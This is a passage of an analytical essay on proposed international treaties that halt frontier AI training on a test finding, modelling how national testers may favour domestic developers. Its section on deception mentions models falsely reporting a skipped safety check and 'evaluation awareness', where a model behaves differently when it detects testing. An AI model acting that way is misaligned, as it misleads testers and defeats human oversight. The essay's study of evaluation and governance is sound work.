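# National testing bodies and leniency toward domestic AI developers under international halt triggers

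## What a collective halt trigger is and who would do the testing

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would stop the training of the most advanced AI models when a test finds something dangerous in one of them. National testing bodies would most likely run these tests. These are government offices that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They would often have to judge a domestic champion, a company whose success its own government treats as a national interest. They may show home leniency, judging that company less strictly than an outside tester would on the same evidence. Rival severity is the opposite fault, being too quick to find problems with another country's firms. Governments that suspect each other of either bias have little reason to trust a decision to halt or not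 to halt.

No treaty of this kind is in force. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, a 2024 Council of Europe convention, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) still treats limits on advanced AI as proposals and assumes that the signatories would be the NATO states and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Any account of who would decide therefore comes from proposals.

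### Training, tests and triggers

Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, its parameters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier training as runs that are larger than any before them and may threaten national or international security. He measures size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold for a frontier run was about 10²⁶ when he wrote. The largest runs last months, and he thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies.

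Counting the operations used to train a model is easier than knowing what the finished model can do. Governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release, which is why, according to Belfield, they use computing power as a stand-in for risk. Tests are meant to supply the missing knowledge. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a particular harmful thing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists candidates including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation. A misalignment test checks whether the model, when left to act, works against what its developers and users intend, for instance by lying to them or gaming the measure of its success. Either kind of test can pass a dangerous model (a missed danger) or fail a safe one (a false alarm).

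A trigger ties a consequence to a test result in advance. AI companies already use triggers in their own safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as "if-then commitments," in which a specific response follows when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. NVIDIA, for example, gives models a risk score and responds to the highest score within the company, by requiring an independent committee to approve a detailed risk assessment.

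A treaty could limit a halt to the developer whose model proved dangerous or, more broadly, to all developers in that country. Suppose a US testing body finds that an American model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid. Under such an own-firm halt, the American developer, or every American developer, stops training while laboratories in China and Europe carry on. Under a collective halt trigger, the same finding stops frontier training in every member country, including the training of models that have passed all their tests. An own-firm halt burdens only the country that reports the finding, while a collective halt spreads the burden and gives every member a direct stake in how carefully the others test. A government has reasons to keep a bad result quiet under both rules, but the reasons differ.

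A trigger also differs from a plain cap on computing power, which forbids training above a certain size regardless of test results. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a cap alone would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models below it. That is an argument for testing what models can do, but a trigger then depends on somebody's verdict rather than on a count of chips and operations.

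### Who decides in the designs on paper

Scholefield and colleagues call their design a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a threshold of computing power, a developer would have to accept audits at intervals during training, some of them by AI safety institutes or other public bodies with deep access to the model. The institutes have to be convinced that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they determine that it does, the member states must ensure that its development pauses. Only that model's development stops, so this is an own-firm halt inside an international treaty. The institutes are to form a network, but the recommendations contain no decision rule specifying how many testers must report a danger before the halt takes effect. If the institute of the developer's own country were satisfied and two foreign institutes were not, it is unclear whose judgment would prevail.

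*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a collective halt among AI developers. When evaluations find a dangerous capability in one company's model, that company pauses, and the other participating companies pause related work too. In its simplest form, the scheme needs no treaty or government involvement. But Scholefield and colleagues note that developers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models, and under this scheme a company's evaluation would also determine whether the other companies pause.

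A third design would certify countries and leave companies to their domestic regulators. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would check whether a country has adopted the shared minimum rules and can reliably enforce them. Countries with lax or unenforced rules would lose certification and, with it, valuable trade. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains that certified countries would refuse goods containing AI from uncertified ones and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. Belfield's plan is similar, with an international agency that would harmonise and monitor domestic regimes and access to advanced chips as the reward. Under either plan, a dangerous finding about one model would not halt development in other countries. Leniency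 toward domestic developers would count against a country only if the international body could detect it in how the regulator works, which is harder than confirming that the regulator exists.

The MIRI draft goes furthest towards a central authority. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, submit all the training code and data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A central Coalition Technical Body then monitors the run. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause of "a training run or class of training runs". A class of runs could span several countries, so this clause is the closest thing in the four designs to a collective halt trigger in treaty form.

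An Executive Council stands above the Technical Body, however, and each of its initial members, the United States and China, can veto the body's decisions. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes no exception for pause orders. In effect, a single objection can prevent a run from starting, because both inspectors must approve it, but a single veto seems to be enough to keep a run going once it has begun. An American inspector prone to rival severity could block a Chinese run at the start, and an American government prone to home leniency could later lift a pause on an American one.

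A collective halt trigger in the full sense would stop frontier training in every member state on the basis of one agreed finding about one model. None of the four designs does this. Such a trigger would need the reach of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the legal force of the other designs, and a tester whose finding all members would accept.

### Why the home body would probably do the testing

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they use it as an ordinary customer would and examine its answers. Grey-box and white-box access let them study its inner workings and, at the fullest level, see its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and fine-tune it (train it further). Tests for the gravest risks tend to need this deeper access, so researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review would leave those tests to public bodies whose staff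 have security clearances.

A security clearance is normally valid only in the country that issued it. Scholefield and colleagues, citing a workshop memo by Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, argue that an institute may be limited to models from its own jurisdiction when a test requires deep access and clearance. In that case, the institutes would need mutual recognition, an agreement by which countries accept each other's results without repeating the tests. The alternatives are cross-national testing, in which one country's body tests another country's model, and pooled testing. In pooled testing, a joint team or an international body runs the tests, or several national bodies combine their verdicts under an agreed rule.

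Trager and colleagues support home testing for a different reason, the fear of leaks. They think that if an international body scrutinised the most advanced firms, technical secrets such as algorithms, data methods and key training settings would probably spread through the monitoring. They mention a belief that some states learned nuclear technology this way through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They also expect leading states to withhold some information even where sharing it would otherwise serve the public. The worry exists between friendly governments too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025), on cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, suggests that the two should align their methods for setting risk thresholds so that each can recognise the other's measurements. It also suggests that they should avoid sharing sensitive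 risks that their monitoring turns up.

The access argument is stated only as a possibility, and cooperation between allies already counts against its strongest form. The UK and US institutes have jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both American models. The MIRI draft supposes that even American and Chinese officials could inspect each other's runs under supervision, with logs of who looked at what and a ban on taking data out of the building. The obstacle is therefore more a lack of trust than a technical impossibility. Rivals trust each other least and have the most reason to suspect each other of leniency, so they are least likely to get access to the results they most want to check.

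Test results are less credible when other countries have to accept the home body's word. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA quoted by Trager and colleagues, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company: a notice that the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less persuasive. Some treaty plans try to address this by making the tester independent of its government. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national AI regulators with adequate independence from political decision-making. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that China, the only country it considers, would have such regulators, and cites cases of weak enforcement in Chinese technology, finance and energy policy. Formal independence alone would not remove the access problem in any country, since the independent regulator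 would still be the only one with inside access.

### Where leniency can enter without a lie

A tester can be lenient without falsifying anything. For example, a national testing body examining whether a domestic developer's new model can help a novice make a biological weapon must make at least five decisions before it reaches a verdict, and it can favor the developer in each one.

The testing body first chooses the tests. It could give the model written questions about biology, or run a randomised trial in which some novices work with the model's help and some without it. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, suggests such a trial because it would persuade policymakers. He argues that a model that cannot answer the written questions is probably safe in this respect, but that answering them does not necessarily make a model dangerous. A tester that uses only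 the questions can therefore dismiss a high score as book knowledge. It can also leave out a subject, and because nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, the omission is hard to criticise.

The next step is elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Changing the wording of a prompt can by itself shift results considerably. One team might spend an afternoon typing plain questions, while another spends three weeks fine-tuning the model and connecting it to laboratory software. Even if both report their scores honestly, an outsider can't tell whether a low score from the first team reflects a weak model or too little effort.

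The threshold also leaves room for leniency. Suppose the trial takes place and 12 percent of novices complete a key step with the model's help, against 8 percent without it. Somebody has to decide whether a difference of four percentage points is dangerous, and there is no natural cutoff. Even thresholds for computing power, which are much easier to state, range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collect. That is a ten-thousandfold difference among people who all favour regulation. A testing body that picks the lenient end of such a range can defend its choice in good faith.

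Timing may be the least visible of the five. In the version of the MIRI agreement on the website If Anyone Builds It, a training run is approved if the central agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the period by giving notice. If a treaty gave national bodies the same rule, a tester could pass a domestic model by doing nothing. It could also order a careful second round of tests late in a run that lasts months, so that the result arrives after the model is finished, when a training halt is much less useful. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, controls have to cover its use as well as its training.

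Last, the body interprets the results, many of which will be ambiguous. If the model writes a usable plan with two serious errors, the tester could count it as a failure or as a plan that a patient novice could repair. The UK institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so "inconclusive" will often be a fair verdict, and the treaty has to specify what follows from it. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene, in which case an inconclusive result lets training continue. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in another treaty proposal, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Under their rule the same result counts against the model, though they admit that the full proof they would like is not yet possible. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also takes the cautious approach, since the institutes must be convinced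 that the risk is acceptable. This helps when an honest tester has doubts, but much less when the tester is easily convinced.

### Why deception leaves more room than capability

A capability is hard to deny once a model has shown it. If the model breaks into a practice network, logs record the break-in, and a second country's testers can give the model the same task. Lenient testers mostly understate capabilities by failing to elicit them, and a tester who tries harder and has enough access can correct that.

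Signs of deception are different because the evidence itself needs interpreting. If a model reports running a safety check that it skipped, one tester may see a lie, while another sees an ordinary error or a habit left over from training that rewarded confident reports. Scher and colleagues write that no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. The tester must also decide whether one such report in a thousand tasks is noise or a warning. The trigger in the MIRI draft covers "behaviors" as well as capabilities, but its only standard is that they be "worrisome."

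A clean result is no easier to interpret. Although a model that cannot pick a lock in a test probably cannot pick one elsewhere, provided the tester tried hard enough, a model that deceives no one in a test may have detected that it was being tested. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports experts' concern that such "evaluation awareness" makes results less reliable. The experts discuss deeper access as a remedy, including access to the model's unedited chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and its internal representations. But they stress that giving outsiders this access exposes trade secrets and creates security vulnerabilities. Those risks would leave most of the relevant material with the home country's testing body, and testers from other countries would have to trust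 its interpretation.

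## Models of when a national tester reports a danger at home

When an American testing body passes an American model, a Chinese official who reads the verdict knows that the body has seen far more of the model than anyone in Beijing has, and that the American government would prefer training to continue. Economists have modelled situations like this since the early 1980s. Their work explains why a tester may give vague answers without lying, and it can be used to roughly compare the tester's incentives under an own-firm halt and a collective one.

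### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself make the sender worse off and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such messages can convey. A sender observes something the receiver cannot see and sends a message about it. The receiver, who knows what the sender wants and interprets the message accordingly, then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the message reveals only a range within which the true value lies, and that messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences move closer together.

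For example, suppose a model's danger lies on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A foreign government wants restrictions that match the danger exactly, while the home tester wants them 5 points looser. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants, so large misses matter much more than small ones. If the foreign government believed exact figures, a tester who observed 60 would report 55. The government would expect this and add 5 points to every report, so the tester would report 50, and so on down. Exact reports therefore cannot be credible.

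Coarse reports can be credible. In this case the tester can report that the danger is below 53, between 53 and 87, or above 87, and the government sets restrictions at the midpoint of the range, roughly 27, 70 or 93. A tester who observes 60 would like restrictions of 55. It cannot understate the danger slightly, and reporting the lowest range would bring restrictions of 27, which it finds far too loose, so it truthfully reports the middle range.

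If the tester wants restrictions 10 points looser, only two ranges remain, below 70 and above 70. At 25 points, its messages carry no information. Because the lowest range is the widest, a lenient tester's reassurances are vaguer than its warnings, and a verdict of "low risk" covers both nearly harmless and moderately dangerous models.

According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, full disclosure is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the messages were noise. Even when useful communication is possible, it may not happen. For example, if a government ignores every foreign test report, foreign testers have no reason to make their reports informative.

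Cheap talk is one of two standard approaches. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. AI test results fall at different points along it. Logs of a model breaking into a practice network are close to verifiable. A judgment that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, or a claim that the testers looked hard and found nothing, is much closer to cheap talk.

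Verifiable evidence can solve the problem only if the receiver knows that the sender looked for a danger. A receiver who knows that the sender has a result will treat silence as bad news, but a testing body that never fine-tuned the model can honestly report that it has nothing to disclose.

### Two supervisors and one bank

Bank supervision is the closest developed model for national testers who must share what they know. Authorities in Belgium, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all supervised the bank Dexia, yet it needed a €6 billion bail-out in 2011 (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019, *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*). Home and host supervisors have conflicting incentives to share information, and D'Hulster's *Cross border banking supervision* traces this problem in the years around the global financial crisis.

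Holthausen and Rønde (2004), in *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, used a cheap-talk model to study the supervision of a bank that operates in more than one country. The national supervisors have different information about the bank, and each cares only about its own country's welfare. They exchange messages that nobody can verify, and the bank then either closes or stays open. Holthausen and Rønde found that the supervisors cannot reach the best closure decisions unless their countries' interests coincide perfectly, and that welfare rises as those interests move closer together. They also found that the bank can shift investments between countries to escape closure. In a later version under the same title, Rønde and Holthausen (2005) showed that the supervisors close some banks that should stay open and keep open some that should close. Giving the decision to a supranational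 supervisor with no information of its own can improve the outcome, especially when national interests are far apart.

Both errors can arise when most of the bank's shareholders live in country A and most of its insured depositors live in country B. Supervisor A gains if the bank stays open, while supervisor B has to compensate depositors if it fails. A therefore plays down bad news about the loans it oversees. If B believes A's report, a failing bank stays open. If B discounts the report, it may close a sound bank, because it can't tell when A's good news is true. Beck, Todorov and Wagner describe a bias in the same direction, with regulators more lenient when foreigners bear more of the losses and own less of the bank.

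National testing bodies correspond to the bank supervisors, and a halt corresponds to closing a bank. A developer could place its training runs in the country with the more lenient tester, much as the bank moves its investments. Missing a danger is like leaving a failing bank open, and a false alarm is like closing a sound one.

But the bank model differs from the AI case in some important ways. Closing a bank leaves its competitors in business, so it resembles an own-firm halt. A collective halt also stops firms in the country that receives the message, which changes what both sides want. In the bank model, each supervisor may have some of the relevant information, whereas an AI developer's home country has nearly all of it, so communication is mostly one-way, as in Crawford and Sobel's original model. Enough banks fail for supervisors to check one another's past assurances against events,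 but nobody can build up such a record on catastrophes.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that the supervisors in the model already have their information, while a testing body decides how much to find out by choosing how much effort to put into elicitation. The model therefore probably understates the room for leniency in AI testing.

### The two halts in numbers

The following figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and their use is to show what the tester's decision depends on.

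Two countries would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. One country's testing body has examined a domestic model and estimates the probability that continued training would lead to catastrophe. If it reports a danger, the halt follows automatically, so in effect the tester decides whether training stops. It weighs only its own country's gains and losses.

Under an own-firm halt, the report stops only the domestic developer. This removes 0.3 of the risk, since foreign developers continue and may run into the same danger. By halting, the country loses 5 from delayed benefits and 10 from giving up its lead. If the probability of danger is *p*, halting reduces the country's expected loss from the danger by 0.3 × 1,000 × *p*. The gain equals the loss of 15 at *p* = 15/300, or 5 percent, and the tester does not report a danger less likely than that.

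Under a collective halt trigger, a report stops frontier training in both countries. This removes 0.9 of the risk. The country loses 5 but none of its lead, because the rival stops too. The threshold for reporting falls to 5/900, or 0.56 percent. The benefit of reporting has tripled and the loss has fallen to a third, so the tester reports dangers a ninth as large as before.

At a danger of 3 percent, for example, the home country would save 9 and lose 15 by halting only its own firm, so the tester stays silent. The country would save 27 and lose 5 under a collective halt.

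An impartial outsider would count the losses of both countries. Under the own-firm halt, the leading country's lead shrinks by 10, which the model assumes is a gain of 10 for its rival, so the two cancel out. The halt then saves the two countries a combined 600 × *p* and costs them a combined 5, so the outsider would halt when *p* is above 0.83 percent. Home leniency is the gap between that threshold and the tester's 5 percent. Under the collective halt with equal costs there is no gap, because both countries have the same savings and the same costs.

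The two countries are unlikely to be affected equally by a collective halt, however, because the one whose companies lead the field has more to lose. If the leader loses 12 and the laggard loses 2, the leader wants a halt only when the probability of disaster is above 12/900, or 1.33 percent, and the laggard wants one above 2/900, or 0.22 percent. For the two together, the threshold is 14/1,800, or 0.78 percent.

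| Danger probability above which each party wants the halt | Leader, whose model is under test | Laggard | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-firm halt | 5% | any, even zero | 0.83% |
| Collective halt, equal costs | 0.56% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| Collective halt, leader pays 12 and laggard 2 | 1.33% | 0.22% | 0.78% |

The last row shows both biases. Between 0.78 and 1.33 percent, the leader's tester shows home leniency by staying quiet about a danger that would justify a halt for the two countries together. Between 0.22 and 0.78 percent, the laggard's tester, if it had access to the leader's model, would show rival severity by calling for a halt that leaves the two countries worse off together. The largest joint net loss is 10 for each error, just below 1.33 percent for leniency and just above 0.22 percent for severity.

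Rival severity is much worse under the own-firm halt. The laggard loses nothing when the leader's developer stops and gains 10 from the lost lead, so it wants a halt even if the model is perfectly safe. Its warnings about the leader's model would therefore give the leader no information, as in the cheap-talk model when interests are directly opposed. Under a collective halt, the laggard also loses something by making an accusation, so the accusation is slightly credible.

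The collective rule also makes a country's threshold independent of whose model is under test, because any finding stops everyone. The laggard would be too quick to report either country's developer, and the leader would be too slow. This bias depends on how much each country loses in a general stop, which governments could try to change directly. If the laggard paid the leader 5 whenever a halt took effect, each would bear a cost of 7, and both would want a halt above 0.78 percent. Without such a payment, a shared threshold of 0.78 percent is too strict for the leader and too lax for the laggard. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) makes a similar point about bank supervision, where common policies may not be optimal for either country.

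### When the collective halt does worse

For an own-firm halt, the cost divided by the share of risk removed is 50 (15 divided by 0.3). The leader's tester is more reluctant to report a danger under a collective halt than under an own-firm halt when the collective halt's ratio is higher than that. If the collective halt removes 0.9 of the risk, this happens when it costs the leader more than 45. That is far above 12, but it is conceivable for a country where frontier AI companies make up much of the stock market's value and a general stop could last for years.

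Even with a cost above 45, the collective halt removes more of the risk once it is triggered. At a cost of 50, the leader reports only above 5.6 percent, slightly later than under the own-firm rule, but the resulting halt removes three times as much of the risk.

Incomplete membership may be a more realistic problem. If a third country stays outside the treaty and continues training, the collective halt might remove only 0.3 of the risk. The leader would also lose its lead to the outsider in addition to the 12, for a total loss of 22. Its tester would then report only if the risk were above 7.3 percent, so the treaty would give it a stronger reason to stay silent than a purely domestic rule would. Secret training by a member would have much the same effect if the leader expected it.

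The comparison also depends on whether the danger is confined to one developer. The figure of 0.3 is based on the assumption that a dangerous capability in one model will soon appear in others. If the problem is instead a fault in one developer's training method, an own-firm halt might remove 0.9 of the risk by itself. The leader's tester would then report above 1.67 percent under the own-firm halt, close to its 1.33 percent under the collective one. The collective halt would cost the two countries 14 instead of 5 and add no safety. If it cost the leader more than 15, the leader's tester would also be more reluctant to report under it. This supports a collective trigger for capabilities that other developers are likely to reach, and perhaps an own-firm rule for signs of misalignment peculiar to one model. But a tester may not know early on which kind of problem it has found.

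A catastrophe may also harm some countries more than others. A model that is good at breaking into foreign power grids may threaten the home country much less than its rival. If the leader would lose only 100 in a catastrophe, its threshold rises to 50 percent under the own-firm halt and to 13.3 percent under the collective halt, in which it loses 12. The collective halt still gives the better incentive, but a threshold of 13.3 percent would let through nearly everything the rival fears. Capabilities with a military use probably pose this kind of unequal threat, and the collective trigger helps least with them in absolute terms.

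A further weakness depends on who can trigger the halt. If each country's tester can do so alone, the halt occurs at the laggard's threshold of 0.22 percent, and every false alarm stops unsuspected developers along with the suspected one. Voting among testers would change that, but it would need separate calculations.

### An impartial decider who knows less

The same illustrative figures can reproduce Rønde and Holthausen's seemingly paradoxical result about the uninformed supranational supervisor. In this example, half of all tested models carry a danger of 4 percent, the other half carry none, and only the home tester knows which is which. With no halt, the two countries together expect to lose 40 for each model tested.

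Under the own-firm rule, the home tester never reports, because the 4 percent danger is below its 5 percent threshold, and the expected loss stays at 40. An international official who knows only the average danger, 2 percent, would halt every one of these developers, since that is above the joint threshold of 0.83 percent. The expected loss would fall to 33, with 28 from remaining risk and 5 from costs. An honest tester with full information would reduce it to 30.5. Half of the official's halts are unnecessary, but the expected loss is still lower than with a well-informed tester who never reports.

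The result reverses under the collective halt with equal costs. The home tester reports every dangerous model, and the expected loss is 9. With the ignorant official, who stops all training every time, the expected loss is 14. A supranational decider therefore helps most under the rule that gives national testers the worst incentives, and it could do harm under a rule that already aligns their incentives.

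Centralisation has further drawbacks in other banking models. Local supervisors ignore harm across the border, but *Monitoring the Supervisors* (Colliard 2013) assumes that they inspect more cheaply. In Colliard's model, a central supervisor first gets some information, for instance from a stress test, and then decides whether a local or a central authority should make the on-site examination. An AI treaty could copy this by having an international body run black-box tests on every model and choose who gets deeper access. But Calzolari and colleagues cite an argument by Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez that local supervisors have less incentive to collect information if somebody else makes the decision. A national testing body in that position would put less effort into eliciting a model's capabilities. *Supranational supervision* documents that central supervision in the euro area removed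 local bias but also led to a loss of information.

Firms adapt to the new supervisor as well. In the model by Calzolari and colleagues, a supranational supervisor lowers the public cost of bank failures if the bank's structure stays the same. But the bank may respond by turning a foreign subsidiary (a separate company with its own liability) into a branch of the parent, or the reverse, and whenever it switches, it is monitored less. Similarly, a treaty that subjects training runs in member countries to a strict central test gives AI developers a reason to train elsewhere or to split one large run among affiliates.

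*Regulation of Multinational Banks in the European Union* (Mikkonen, 2006) suggests that an impartial regulator may not be the strictest. A regulator who cares about everyone's welfare will threaten to close a bank if it is careless, but closing it afterward would destroy value, so the regulator prefers to let it continue. The bank knows this and takes more risk. A host-country regulator ignores the profits that go to foreign owners, so its threat to close the bank's local subsidiary is more believable. Mikkonen finds that national regulation can therefore work better than a common regulator, at least where the foreign unit is a small subsidiary.

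For halt triggers, this implies that some strictness from a rival country's tester could be useful. A developer that expects an international body to forgive a nearly finished training run will be less careful than one that expects no sympathy from a foreign tester. Mikkonen also examines a supranational authority that can veto a national decision to liquidate a bank, and concludes that such a veto seldom improves welfare. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft has a similar power, since it can overturn a pause order by a single veto.

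### Professional testers and their governments

All of these models assume that the tester pursues its country's interest. A fair objection is that the people who test AI models are mostly scientists and engineers, who don't weigh a loss of 10 from a lost lead against a loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe. They want to get the answer right, and their standing among colleagues in other countries depends on it, so a model of selfish national supervisors may not describe them.

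The objection has some force, but how much depends on the halt rule. Suppose the testing body gives losses and gains abroad half the weight of those at home. Under the own-firm halt, the reporting threshold of the leader's tester falls from 5 percent to 2.2 percent. Under the collective halt with unequal costs, it falls from 1.33 percent to 0.96 percent. In this example the choice of rule matters more than the tester's impartiality, because the half-impartial tester under the own-firm halt is still more lenient than the wholly nationalist tester under the collective one.

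Testers don't control what happens to their findings. Governments set the budgets of national testing bodies and can decide whether and when a report appears. If conscientious scientists find a 2 percent danger in a domestic champion's model and the ministry's threshold is 5 percent, the ministry can ask for more tests or withhold the report on national security grounds. The effective threshold is therefore the higher of the scientists' and the ministry's. A collective halt with unequal costs would lower the ministry's threshold to 1.33 percent, so the ministry would have no reason to block this report.

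A ministry that controls its national tester can suppress a warning about a domestic model much more easily than it can make scientists announce a danger they don't believe exists in a foreign one. Professional integrity is therefore a better safeguard against undue severity toward rivals than against leniency at home. It doesn't fully prevent severity either, because the ministry can pay for months of work on foreign models and only a week on domestic ones. The findings could then be lopsided even though the scientists report them sincerely.

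A tester's concern for its own reputation can also be enough to make it lenient. In Boot and Thakor's 1993 model, as summarised by Mikkonen, a bank regulator wants to be seen as a competent monitor. Closing a bank makes the public think less of the regulator's earlier supervision, so the regulator closes banks less often than it should. A testing body that approved a model in March would face similar embarrassment if it reported a serious danger in the same training run in June. Boot and Thakor propose separating monitoring from the closure decision. For AI, one team would monitor the training run, and another, with no earlier approvals to defend, would decide whether the evidence meets the treaty's threshold. The second team could be foreign or international, provided the first team shares its findings.

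## Models of how suspicion of lenient testing affects a treaty

If a treaty runs for two years and no testing body reports a danger, the models may all have been safe, or a tester may have ignored one that wasn't. To decide whether to keep complying, a foreign government needs to know how strict the other country's tester is. A record with no findings is poor evidence of this, because it looks the same whether the models were safe or the tester was lenient.

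### How a clean record lowers trust

In an illustrative example, country A believes there is an 80 percent chance that country B's tester is strict and a 20 percent chance that it is lenient. A also believes that one frontier model in ten is dangerous. A strict tester reports 80 percent of the dangerous models it tests and a lenient one 20 percent, and neither raises false alarms. A therefore expects a strict tester to report a danger in 8 percent of its tests and a lenient one in 2 percent, so 92 percent of a strict tester's tests and 98 percent of a lenient one's come back clean.

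A lenient tester is slightly more likely than a strict one to report a clean test, so A should trust B's tester slightly less after each clean test. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds that the tester is strict, which start at 4 to 1, by 0.92/0.98, or 0.939. One test lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.79, but the effect accumulates.

| Clean tests in a row | Chance of this record from a strict tester | Chance from a lenient tester | A's belief that B's tester is strict |
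|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.80 |
| 10 | 43% | 82% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 19% | 67% | 0.53 |
| 30 | 8% | 55% | 0.38 |

This calculation holds even if no one behaved badly. If all thirty models were safe, a perfect tester would have produced the same record.

The decline in A's trust depends on its confidence that one model in ten is dangerous. If A thinks it equally likely that the true rate is one in fifty, it will attribute some of the clean results to safe models, and its trust in the tester after twenty clean tests will be 0.70 instead of 0.53. But governments that sign a treaty to halt AI training have presumably concluded that dangerous models are fairly common, so a long run of clean tests should worry them most.

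### When a country stays in

Suppose that, compared with the treaty ending, a country gains B if both sides apply it honestly and loses S if it complies while its rival shields its own firms. If *b* is the probability the country assigns to the rival's tester being strict, staying is worth *b*B − (1 − *b*)S on average, and leaving is worth zero. The country stays as long as *b* is greater than S/(B + S).

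With B = 10 and S = 15, the threshold is 0.6. In the example, A's belief is 0.61 after fifteen clean tests and 0.59 after sixteen, so A leaves after the sixteenth, even if every model was safe and B's tester was fully strict. If B's tester examines four frontier models a year, A leaves after four years. If A also thinks the danger rate may be one in fifty, it stays until about the fifty-fifth test. B is making the same calculation about A's tester, and a government that expects the other to leave soon has a reason to leave first.

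A different condition appears in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on using secure processors attached to AI chips to verify what the chips are doing. They ask when a country would be tempted to cheat in secret, and they count mutual compliance as worth 1 and losing the race, or a catastrophe, as worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay if the value of winning, times the chance that the race ends without catastrophe, times the chance that the first cheater wins, is below 1. With a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74. (Their text adds that cooperation is stable whatever that chance is once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, which would be two thirds here. Their own inequality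 gives one third.)

Aarne and Petrie assume that each side knows whether the other has been caught, which leaves out suspicion, but their figures can be used in the staying condition. If the treaty ends openly and each side has an even chance in the race, each can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675. A country that complies while its rival cheats can expect about 0.35, because the rival then wins with probability 0.74. B and S are therefore both about 0.325, and the country stays while its belief is above 0.5. If quicker detection cuts the cheater's chance of winning to 0.6, S falls to 0.135 and the threshold to 0.29. In the example of the clean record, A would then leave after the thirty-sixth test instead of the twenty-second. Quick detection makes cheating less attractive and makes it safer to stay in a treaty with a partner one doubts.

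The loss S probably grows with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop advancing their models, but their chip stocks keep growing, doubling every six months in the example. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. One that resumed at month 24 would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap is unchanged. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring.

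Gan finds that cooperation can hold as long as the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, which in the example is until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit moves to month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, there is no agreement to begin with. Safety research that both sides carry out and verify extends the limit to month 25.5. These dates come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they are weak evidence about how long a real pause would last. The finding that cooperation becomes harder to sustain over time is more credible, since it follows from chips accumulating while models do not advance.

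The two kinds of erosion add up. If S rose from 15 to 25 during a pause, the staying threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.71, and A would fall below it after eight clean tests. Racing by both sides also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, so there is no reason to expect a collapsed treaty to restart by itself.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output or the level of demand, so it can't tell whether a low price means that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak.

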